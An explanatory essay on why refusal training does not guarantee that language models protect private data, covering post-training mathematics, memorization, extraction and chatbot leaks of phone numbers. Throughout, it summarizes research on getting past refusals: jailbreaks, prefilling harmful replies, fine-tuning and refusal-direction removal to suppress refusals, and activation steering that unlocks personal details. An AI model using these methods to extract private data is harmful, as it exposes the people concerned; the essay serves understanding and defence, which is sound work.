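# Why training an AI model to refuse is not a data protection guarantee

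## What refusal training is and what a data protection guarantee would be

In refusal training, a developer teaches a language model to decline certain requests, including requests for private information about people. A data protection guarantee would be a stated limit on how much private data a system can leak that holds however people phrase their requests. Lawmakers, companies and users often mistake refusal training for such a guarantee. The mistake is understandable, because a chatbot that declines on privacy grounds appears to have the information and to be keeping it safe.

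The technology journalist Matt Novak asked five chatbots for his phone number in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026). Anthropic's Claude declined, citing "serious privacy concerns", and declined again when he said that Novak had once given him the number but he had forgotten it. Grok, Perplexity and Google's Gemini also declined. ChatGPT gave him a number he had used for many years before moving to Australia. It had apparently taken the number from a PDF of a freedom-of-information request he sent to a US agency in 2016.

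A stranger who received Claude's refusal could not tell from it where the number was stored, or whether it was stored at all. The number might be in the model's weights, which are the values set by training that determine what a model outputs. It might be in a document store or on a web page that software around the model can search, or in the company's logs if an earlier user had typed it into a chat. Gemini refused to give out Novak's number even though it was available. When he typed in a number that he hands out freely and asked whose it was, Gemini named him.

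In *Dear Chatbots*, Sherman (2026), a scholar at the US privacy organization EPIC, asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide "someone's home address", without naming anyone. All four declined, and Claude said that this "would be sharing private personal information without their consent". Sherman ran the test for another reason, but it shows that the presence of data cannot have caused these refusals, because there was no particular person whose address could be withheld. When Sherman asked where else he might find an address, Gemini listed people-search sites by name.

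Large-scale measurements of disclosure have the same ambiguity. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the companion app Replika, found that the systems did not disclose users' personal details 69.5%, 68.4% and 85.8% of the time in three successive settings. It cautions against attributing the higher third rate to more refusals, because the systems had stored memory to disclose from in the first two settings, which makes nondisclosure there better evidence of refusal. Outright refusals were most common for identifiers (31.3%) and rare for preferences (4.8%).

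A model can also reveal private data when nobody asks for it. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records a British case in which a user asked Meta's assistant for a train company's contact details and got a private individual's phone number. Refusal training teaches a model to recognize requests for private data, and the user had not made such a request.

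### How a language model is built

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. Given an input text, called a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The software usually picks with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

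The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of developing a model. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, they run this text through the model and adjust its weights to improve its predictions. This produces a base model, which only continues the text it receives. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers and on ratings of answers.

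Refusal training is part of post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the traditional version, in which a model learns either to help as fully as it can or to refuse outright, depending on whether the company's policy allows the request. For GPT-5, the company moved to a method called safe-completions, which focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the request is allowed. Both methods shape the text of the model's replies. Anyone who has the weights can later fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, and this can change the replies again.

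In the last stage before release, the developer adds other software around the model. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Some of the added software consists of filters that block certain inputs or outputs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports results for the model on its own against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal training, and notes that classifiers in the finished product make such attacks much harder. Developers combine safeguards because they expect single ones to fail. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this strategy, called defence-in-depth, as a way to limit the damage when one does.

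OpenAI also filters its training data to "reduce personal information", but it still trains on any personal information the filter misses.

### Behavior, confidentiality and data protection law

A model's behavior is what it outputs in response to prompts. Confidentiality is a property of data, and it means that people with no right to the data cannot get them through the model or by any other route. A system can behave impeccably and still fail to keep data confidential. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 chats with Grok. The cause was a "share" button that users might press to send a conversation to a friend. The chats included medical questions, business details and at least one password. People could find them without prompting Grok, so its training could not have prevented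 the exposure.

Data protection in the legal sense is wider again. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a lawful basis before it collects or uses personal data at all, and the people concerned have rights to see their data, to have errors corrected and, in many cases, to have the data deleted. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection*, an explainer that the campaigning charity published in August 2024, argues that the only basis open to developers is their "legitimate interest", and that indiscriminate scraping of the web cannot meet that test. The large US developers see it differently: as Sherman recounts, they have consistently maintained that they may scrape whatever is publicly available. Whoever is right, the dispute concerns what went into the model and on what authority. A chatbot that never disclosed a single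 phone number would leave it exactly where it was. The same goes for deletion, since a person who asks a company to erase a record has not received what they asked for if the company trains the model to stop mentioning it. (Whether the weights themselves hold personal data is a further legal question with its own test.)

Confidentiality, which is narrower than data protection, can fail through a language model in four ways. The first is memorization, in which the model stores particular training text in its weights in a recoverable form. This text can surface in an ordinary answer. The second is extraction, in which someone gets the model to output training text it memorized. The third is membership inference, in which someone works out from the model's behavior whether a given record was in its training data. This is harmful when the data are, for instance, the files of one clinic's patients.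 The fourth is a leak through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. RAG can expose those documents to the wrong reader, sometimes through prompt injection, in which the model reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, rates extraction as a more severe threat than membership inference because extraction recovers the data themselves.

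### Threat models and guarantees

How open each of these routes is depends on the attacker. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what access they have and what they want. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets one out in detail. Its attacker has a released model and can query it, read the probabilities it assigns to tokens, and fine-tune it. The attacker knows what form the answers take but has no real private records and no copy of the model's earlier version. They want to recover links between people and their email addresses that the model had learned but produced less readily after further training on unrelated text.

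In one comparison, fine-tuning on examples that a model had generated itself raised recovery of the addresses from 42% to 63%. The same approach did not help recovery from a matched model that had never seen the addresses. Li and colleagues call such links "hidden", but they use the word only to describe behavior, because low recovery from direct questions does not show whether the links were deleted or remain intact. The training that hid the addresses was not refusal training, so the figures do not apply to a commercial chatbot, but the lesson about threat models does. An attacker who can fine-tune a model is far stronger than one who can only type questions, and a test that uses typed questions does not show what the stronger attacker could recover.

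A data protection guarantee is a stated limit on leakage that holds for every attacker within a stated threat model, including attacks nobody has tried. A refusal test covers only the requests that the testers made. OpenAI's standard test for GPT-5, for example, included personal data as one category. OpenAI's recent models did so well on the test as a whole that it no longer distinguished between them, so the company built a harder set from conversations that earlier models had handled poorly. It warns that error rates on this set do not represent ordinary traffic. Both tests are reasonable ways to compare models, but neither establishes a limit on what a model might reveal in response to other requests. The grading checks whether a reply breaks OpenAI's policy, so it measures the model's behavior.

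Testing can limit how often a passage is wrongly called memorized, but a data protection guarantee would need to limit how often memorized passages are missed. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compare the probability a model gives to a suspected training passage with the probabilities it gives to similar passages that it cannot have seen. They call the suspected passage memorized only if it clears a threshold, which caps the rate of false alarms at a level they choose beforehand, provided that the comparison passages really are similar and were absent from training. The threshold does not cap the rate of misses, so a passage below it may still be in the weights. Failure to extract a text is also no evidence that the developer left it out of the training data.

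A limit on leakage could rest on access control or differential privacy, but it cannot rest on a record of good replies alone. With access control, software outside the model enforces rules about which data a user's request may reach. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a training process produces.

### Repeated attempts

Even for the requests that testers did try, a low failure rate protects less than one might expect. Let p be the probability that a refusal fails on a single try. The refusal holds with probability 1 - p, and it holds n times running with probability (1 - p)^n if the tries are independent. The probability of at least one failure in n tries is therefore

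1 - (1 - p)^n

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) illustrates the formula with a fair coin, which has a 75% chance of coming up heads at least once in two flips and a 99.9% chance in ten. If a refusal fails on average once in 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5% over 100 tries and passes 50% at 693 tries. A short script can send 5,000 requests, and over that many tries the chance of at least one failure is about 99.3%, since (0.999)^5,000 is about 0.0067.

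*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula to extraction, with p as the probability that a model reproduces a given training passage. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by having an open model, Pythia 6.9B, generate 1,000 continuations, and the observed frequencies matched the predicted ones. In an example from a larger Pythia model, the usual test, which always takes the most likely next token, failed to recover a passage that random sampling would produce 16.2% of the time, or about once in six tries. One success is enough, they explain, because an attacker can often verify a phone number or credit card number elsewhere and so identify the true answer among wrong ones. The attacker needs this check because a failed refusal is not always a leak. The model may invent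 a number, or give the number of someone else with the same name, as ChatGPT did when Novak pressed it for a second one.

The independence assumption may not hold. It requires that every try has the same probability of failure and that no try affects another. Asking the same model one question in fresh conversations, with random choice of tokens, comes close to meeting these conditions. But if the software always picks the most likely token, every answer is the same and repetition gains nothing. If the rate of 1 in 1,000 is an average over many wordings, one wording may work every time, and an attacker who finds it doesn't need to repeat it. An attacker who learns from each refusal and rewords the request can succeed more often than the formula predicts. A company can reduce the risk by limiting how many requests each user may send, which caps n, although the cap is weaker if one person can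 open many accounts.

The formula also shows that a test with no failures establishes little. A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 independent tries can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%, and only for requests like the ones in the test. Cooper and colleagues found that, for some books and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model, a 50-token passage can count as memorized even when the chance of the model producing it on a single try is only about 1 in 10^27. No realistic number of tries would produce such a passage, so a tester who asked for it would see no failures even though it is in the model's weights.

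## How refusal is trained into a model and what it leaves in place

Refusal training changes which answers a model gives, but its objective doesn't include deleting what the model has stored. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows what post-training does by giving two models the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of web text about executive orders and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models had the fact, and post-training changed how the assistant presented it. Post-training can also teach an assistant to withhold a fact that may remain in its weights.

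### From example refusals to a trained assistant

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the three stages usually used. In the first, the developer fine-tunes the base model on example conversations, some of which pair a request, such as one for a private person's home address, with a polite refusal. Training raises the probability of each token of the refusal, given the tokens before it. The example normally doesn't contain the address, so it lowers the chance of disclosure only indirectly, because making the model more likely to open with "I" makes other openings less likely.

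In the second stage, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and people choose the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The scores follow a simple rule, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

exp(reward of A) / [exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)]

Only the difference between the two scores matters. If a refusal scores one unit higher than a disclosure, the rule predicts that people will prefer the refusal about 73% of the time.

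The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity that the algorithm tries to maximize is

average reward − β × (divergence of the new model from the earlier one)

The "earlier model" is the one from the end of the first stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the earlier model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like the ones it learned from, and without a penalty the new model could collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. Their own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), pursues the same objective without a separate reward model by training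 directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The penalty therefore discourages any change in the model's answers that does not improve their ratings. This helps the developer by keeping the assistant fluent and knowledgeable. But it also tends to preserve the earlier model's behavior wherever the reward model has not been trained to penalize it, including any tendency to reveal a person's address from the training data.

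### The ideal solution and a worked example

The objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt,

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that the logarithm of the new probability equals the logarithm of the old one, plus reward/β, plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the formula.

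Because an exponential is always greater than zero, any answer the earlier model could give keeps some probability, however badly the reward model scores it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that lowering β brings the probability of rejected answers closer to zero but never to zero. Training without the penalty would not bring it to zero either, because a standard language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability.

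Suppose that when a user asks for a certain person's address, the earlier model gives it with probability 0.2 and refuses with probability 0.8, so the odds of disclosure are 1 to 4. Suppose also that β is 0.1 and that refusing earns one more unit of reward than disclosing, which corresponds to 73% of raters preferring refusal. The formula multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(1/0.1), which is about 22,000, so the odds of disclosure fall to about 1 to 88,000.

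If someone instead asks for the same address in a wording for which the reward model scores refusal and disclosure equally, the multiplier is exp(0) = 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4. Between these cases, the protection shrinks quickly as the extra reward for refusing falls. The last column of the table applies the formula for repeated attempts from the previous section.

| Extra reward for refusing | Odds of disclosure after training | Tries needed for at least an even chance of one disclosure |
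|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 88,000 | about 61,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 594 | 412 |
| 0.2 | 1 to 30 | 21 |
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 4 |

Although no answer reaches probability zero, a small enough probability protects as well as zero does. But the protection depends on how the request is worded. The reward model learned from a limited set of ratings and has to extrapolate to every request that nobody rated. An attacker who tries one wording after another is looking for the case shown in the bottom row of the table.

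The formula also implies that two answers with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the earlier model, which matters for memorized data. If the earlier model gave the correct address with probability 0.15 and various wrong ones with a total probability of 0.05, a reward model with no record of the address will score all of these disclosures alike. The correct address then stays three times as likely as the wrong ones combined. In the ideal case, someone who gets past the refusal receives an answer as accurate as the earlier model would have given.

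### How real training departs from the ideal

The same weights produce the answers to every prompt, so an algorithm cannot set the probabilities for each prompt separately, although the formula assumes it can. Dymetman argues that when a model cannot match the ideal solution, a low β pushes it toward a handful of high-scoring answers. He analyzes training on tasks where software can check the answer, such as mathematics. In refusal training, the same effect might make a model refuse more uniformly than the formula predicts. He also notes that some recent work drops the penalty, and the formula does not describe such training.

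Reinforcement learning can also leave unsafe behavior in place because it acts only on answers that the model produces during training. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which the small model Qwen3-4B wrote eight answers to each harmful prompt. The researchers then discarded every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because such prompts give the algorithm nothing to compare. This sensibly saves computing time, but if a prompt leads to an unsafe answer once in 100 tries, all eight answers will be safe about 92% of the time, and the prompt will be dropped from the training set with its rare failure uncorrected.

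Preference training can even reduce refusals. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, but both probabilities can fall in the process, which makes other answers more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that using DPO to train Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The cause was training pairs in which the model's internal representations of the two answers were very similar, and removing those pairs largely fixed the problem.

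In another case, training scores improved but behavior did not change. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model that learned during DPO to rank preferred answers above rejected ones almost perfectly. When the model wrote its own answers to 16 new harmful requests, it refused none of them. The training set was small and the model already had a strong tendency to comply, so a large developer would probably do better. Even so, a developer's training scores are poor evidence that a model will refuse.

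### Refusal in the first few tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

Training can make a disclosure rare by lowering the first factor without changing the second. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) call this pattern shallow safety alignment and report finding it in Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, and Llama 2's assistant version began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

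Whether a model refuses depends largely on how its reply begins. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues made its replies start with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with a slightly longer apology it fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining usually go on declining. Refusal training can therefore work by teaching the model little more than how to begin a refusal.

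Qi and colleagues compared the token probabilities of the base and assistant models at each position in harmful answers. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer, the assistant version of Llama 2 completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time with five tokens supplied and 57.0% of the time with 40. An attacker can do this only by running the model themselves or by using an interface that lets them write the start of its reply.

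The way developers collect training data helps explain the pattern. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, rather than beginning a dangerous answer and then changing their minds. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely begins a harmful answer, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation. A model tends to continue as it began, which weakens the training signal at later tokens, so most of the learning happens at the tokens that start the refusal. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports the same concentration in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a newer model than those Qi and colleagues used.

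These studies all tested harmful instructions, such as requests for help with a burglary, and not requests for personal data. Developers teach both kinds of refusal with the same methods, so privacy refusals are probably shallow too. If they are, the second factor in the product matters a great deal for memorized data, because a model that has memorized a phone number can still complete it correctly once the words that introduce it are in place.

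Developers can make refusal extend further into an answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. When the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and its scores on ordinary tasks barely changed. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a staged version of DPO that suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, on average across three models. Both methods improve resistance to attacks that steer the start of an answer, but they still work by making the model less likely to produce certain text. Unlearning, a separate family of methods, tries to remove the knowledge itself.

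The deeper version of Llama 2 also remained vulnerable to deliberate fine-tuning. In the standard version, Qi and colleagues raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% with six small updates to the weights, using 100 harmful examples. When they limited how far fine-tuning on such examples could shift the probabilities of the first few tokens, the rate was 4.6%. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose this limit on its customers, but people who download published weights could fine-tune without it.

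### Refusal directions and layers

Researchers have also looked for refusal in the model's internal workings. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A direction is a particular pattern of change in those numbers. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses. To find it, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, subtract the average activations for a set of harmless prompts from the average for a set of harmful ones. Removing that direction from the activations while the model runs suppresses refusals, and adding it produces more of them.

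Wang and colleagues translated their prompts into 13 languages besides English and tested three small open models in detail. Removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts alone raised compliance with harmful requests to around 90% or more in the other languages. This requires the model's weights and a few hundred example prompts, but no retraining. The models could still answer afterward, which suggests that the mechanism controlling refusal is at least partly separate from the knowledge used to answer.

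The same study gives a real-world example of the bottom row of the table above. Without any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of 572 harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. For Gemma 2 9B, the most cautious of the three models, the rates were 0.4% and 56.6%. Refusal training had worked well for most of the languages but had little effect in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that outside English, the models often failed to separate harmful from harmless prompts internally, so the signal to refuse was weak.

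Refusal also seems to depend much more on some weights than on others. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) took two pairs of models, each with one model that had extra safety training and one that didn't. They copied selected weights from the safer model into the other and counted how many refusals transferred. For each pair, they used 90 harmful prompts that the safer model had refused and the other had answered.

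Copying the weights of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, transferred 63 of the 90 refusals in the first pair and 42 in the second. Copying the attention weights, which combine information from different tokens, transferred 17 and 5. Layers 8 to 11 were the most useful group of feed-forward layers in every search the researchers ran. However, the researchers could not cleanly isolate refusal. Adding further layers from the safer model sometimes reduced refusals, and in the first pair, copying all the feed-forward weights also made the model refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts.

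Arditi and colleagues found a single direction for refusal, but some work that Zong and colleagues cite finds several related directions. In either case, people who hold the model's weights can weaken refusal with few resources, which matters more for data protection than the number of directions. None of these experiments shows what private data a model contains, because the researchers measured only whether it complied with requests.

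### What a model still holds when it refuses

Lambert describes a popular view, which he calls the elicitation theory, that the base model determines most of what the assistant can do and post-training draws it out. A stronger version, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pre-training and that later training mainly teaches it a style. Lambert thinks the stronger version is wrong, because reinforcement learning on mathematics and similar tasks now improves reasoning substantially. He expects even the elicitation theory to hold only where post-training is light. This dispute does not settle whether a model keeps the information it refuses to give. A model can gain new skills in post-training without losing information it already had, and it can also forget some of that information by accident. To find out, researchers have to examine the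 internals of models that refuse requests.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, did this with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple statistical model, here a form of linear regression, that predicts a quantity from a language model's activations. They used jailbreaks to get three open models to give numbers they would normally refuse to give, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. Then they gave each model a harmless sentence that only mentioned the country or occupation, recorded the activations, and trained a probe to predict the number from them.

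The correlation between the probe's predictions and the jailbroken answers exceeded 0.8 in all three models for the average IQ of countries. For questions about occupations, correlations were mostly around 0.7 in the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, and some exceeded 0.9. They were noticeably lower in the two smaller models. Since the harmless sentence contained no request for sensitive information, the jailbreak could not have put the information into those activations.

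The researchers also trained probes on the base models, which do not refuse, and applied them to the assistant versions. In some cases these probes predicted the assistants' jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained on the assistants themselves. This is fairly direct evidence that post-training can leave an internal representation intact while the model stops expressing it. The probes transferred best for countries, and often poorly for political figures and invented names, the two categories that most resemble personal data.

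A more basic limit is that the probes predict what a model would say, which Shrivastava and Holtzman do not claim is true. Many of their questions have no reliable answer. For example, a model may associate an occupation with a low IQ because of prejudice in its training text, in which case the probe recovers a stereotype. To find out whether a customer's medical record survives in a model's weights, a company would need a test with a known correct answer.

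In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models questions from public opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa and compared the answers with 1.53 million responses from people there. Their most useful case is OLMo 3, because the Allen Institute for AI released the model at every stage of its training, which lets outsiders see what each stage changed (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

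After training on examples, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 refused 9.3% of the time on 29 sensitive questions about subjects such as religious tolerance and domestic violence. The refusal rate rose to 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. Over the same three stages, the accuracy of the answers it did give went from 0.599 to 0.670 to 0.667, where 1 is a perfect match with the survey average. The refusal rate nearly quadrupled with no sign that the model had lost information.

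Zahraei and colleagues examined refused questions separately, since accuracy on answered questions doesn't cover them. At the point where a model began to refuse, they used the probabilities it gave to the permitted answers to infer what it would have replied. Across the models, these withheld answers were slightly more accurate than the answers the models gave, at 0.718 against 0.690. This difference holds only on average, because the readings for individual questions shift when the researchers relabel the options. Weakening the refusal direction also led the models to give answers they had previously withheld.

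Refusal does not always increase with each training stage. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the smaller OLMo 3 7B on harmful requests. On one benchmark, the share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after training on examples, then rose to 3.9% in the finished assistant. On another, it fell from 35.4% to 4.8%, then rose to 9.8%. The increase came from the DPO stage. This is compatible with the survey results, since a model can become more reluctant to answer survey questions and somewhat more willing to help with harmful requests. But it shows that an added training stage can't be assumed to add protection.

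Opinion surveys also test a different kind of knowledge from phone numbers. The views of a whole country appear in many documents, and a model might keep them through post-training more easily than a detail it saw only once or twice. The most relevant experiment on facts about named people is in *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage* (Nakka, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which asked seven open models one plain question about each of 863 public figures whose sexual orientation is publicly known. The share of replies that disclosed an orientation ranged from 1.5% to 84%, depending on the model. Even successive models from Meta differed greatly, so one model's refusal to answer such questions is little evidence that another will refuse.

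Nakka and colleagues then altered the internal activations of three of the models to make disclosure more likely, a technique called activation steering. An attacker needs the model's weights to do this, along with some examples of questions the model refuses and questions it answers. Training all the probes that showed where to intervene took less than two minutes. The test of Llama 2 7B covered 769 people about whom the model had at first disclosed nothing. After steering, it disclosed an orientation for 628 of them, or 81.6%. The rates for the other two models were 96.0% and 80.3%.

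These rates overstate what an attacker would reliably learn. The researchers tried 66 combinations of settings and counted a person's information as disclosed if any one of them worked. Not every case began as a refusal, because for some of the 769 people the model had originally said that it lacked the information or had given a vague reply. Most importantly, the disclosed information could be false. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, as a fact-checker, and it classified at least one reply as containing accurate personal information for 505 of the 628 people, or about 66% of the original 769.

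Even a correct reply may be a guess. Sexual orientation has few common values, so a model that guesses will often be right, especially with 66 chances. Some replies included the names of partners, which are harder to guess and so are better evidence of memorization. The researchers checked replies by hand only until they had confirmed ten people for each model. Their results show that some true personal details survived refusal training and came out when the refusals stopped, but they do not give a dependable estimate of how many. All the people were public figures, and the three models the researchers steered had at most about nine billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open models.

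## How training data come to be stored in a model's weights

The private details that survive refusal training got into the weights earlier, mostly in pre-training, and no developer had to put them there on purpose. Pre-training improves a model's next-token predictions by reducing a penalty, which for a whole passage is

−log P(passage) = −log P(first token) − log P(second token, given the first) − …

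Often the penalty falls because the model learns general rules, such as those of grammar or arithmetic, that make the next token easier to predict in millions of documents. But no general rule predicts a particular phone number. A model that has learned only what phone numbers look like gives each digit a probability of about 1/10, so it gives a ten-digit number a probability of about 1 in 10 billion. The penalty on that number can fall much further only if the weights store information about it specifically.

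Whether a model stores a passage from its training data depends largely on how often the passage is repeated and how large the model is. Each time the passage appears, training moves the weights a little toward reproducing it, while the rest of the training text moves them in other directions and can undo the change. A passage that appears 500 times moves the weights toward reproducing it 500 times. A larger model has more room to store a passage without disturbing what it has already learned. Researchers still can't fully explain why a model stores one passage and not a similar one.

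### Why rare examples get memorized

A well-trained model may memorize unusual examples that appear only once in its training data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows why, using a mathematical model of classification tasks such as naming the bird in a photograph. Real data contain some common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones. Suppose a training set of n examples includes a single picture of some unusual kind. Memorizing its label improves accuracy on later pictures if that kind makes up about 1/n of all pictures, but gains almost nothing if the kind is far rarer. One example is not enough to determine which case applies, so the most accurate learner memorizes the rare examples that don't help along with those that do.

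Fitting examples that are the only one of their kind can make a learner much more accurate. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 kinds of example, with the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one of their kind, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner's.

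The theorem suggests that developers cannot eliminate memorization just by training more skillfully, because some memorization improves models. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends this argument by suggesting that memorized rare examples also help a model combine features. The theorem concerns labels, however, so it does not prove that a language model must store anybody's address.

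### Definitions of memorization

Researchers measure memorization in several ways, and the same model can look prone to leaking data under one definition and safe under another. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave a model the true beginning of a training passage, had it continue with the most likely token at each step, and counted the passage as memorized if the next 50 tokens matched exactly. Text that passes this test is called discoverable. The test requires the training data, which an outsider usually lacks, but someone who knows the standard opening of a hospital letter is in a similar position to the tester.

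In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues define extractable memorization as text that an attacker can recover without having the training data. They prompted nine open models with short snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each, and searched for matches in the training data. Each model produced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorized strings of 50 tokens. In an earlier attack of the same kind on GPT-2, people had to check the outputs by searching the web, so they confirmed only about 600 examples, far fewer than the attack had extracted.

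A third definition compares models trained with and without a given document:

memorization of x = average accuracy on x after training with x − average accuracy on x after training without x

For *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. A document's score is the average share of its tokens predicted correctly by models trained on it, minus the average share for models not trained on it. A report printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, a news story about a suspended student scored 0.28, and near-identical articles about stock options scored under 0.04. Heavily duplicated text scores low because removing one copy leaves the others in place. Of all the definitions of memorization, this one comes closest to what a person would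 want to know about their own record, but it requires hundreds of training runs, which rules it out for a large commercial model.

Hayes and colleagues use the formula for repeated attempts to define a passage as extractable if a given number of tries is likely enough to produce it. They tested this definition on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that are in the Pythia models' training data. The usual single-try test recovered 1.3% of the emails from Pythia 2.8B, but with no limit on tries the figure rose to 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The single-try test can also overstate the risk. An attacker who wanted at least an even chance of recovering each email needed more than 17 tries to match the 1.3% for Pythia 2.8B.

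With unlimited tries, however, "extractable" loses its practical meaning. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractably memorized only if it clears their threshold for memorization and a realistic number of tries will almost certainly produce it. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, and for comparison they used a novel the same author published after the model's training. The model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% was recoverable word for word within 100,000 tries, or 18.7% if near-copies count.

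### The 50-token threshold

Most of these tests count only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Nasr and colleagues chose this length by checking news articles written after the largest public training sets were assembled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlaps longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe. The number of words varies with the text, and 50 tokens averaged only 25 words in the training data that Carlini and colleagues used, which include computer code.

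A model can sometimes produce a shorter match without having memorized the passage. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 from later entries. The model correctly continued 7.54% of the training passages for 10 tokens, but also about 1.8% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. At 50 tokens, it matched 0.74% of the training passages and only one later passage, which turned out to be in the training data.

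The threshold is now disputed in copyright litigation. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, pooled from about 100 times as much generated text as the book contains. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. Cooper helped design a rival measure, but the objection is strong because *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* did not run the same test on books the models had never seen.

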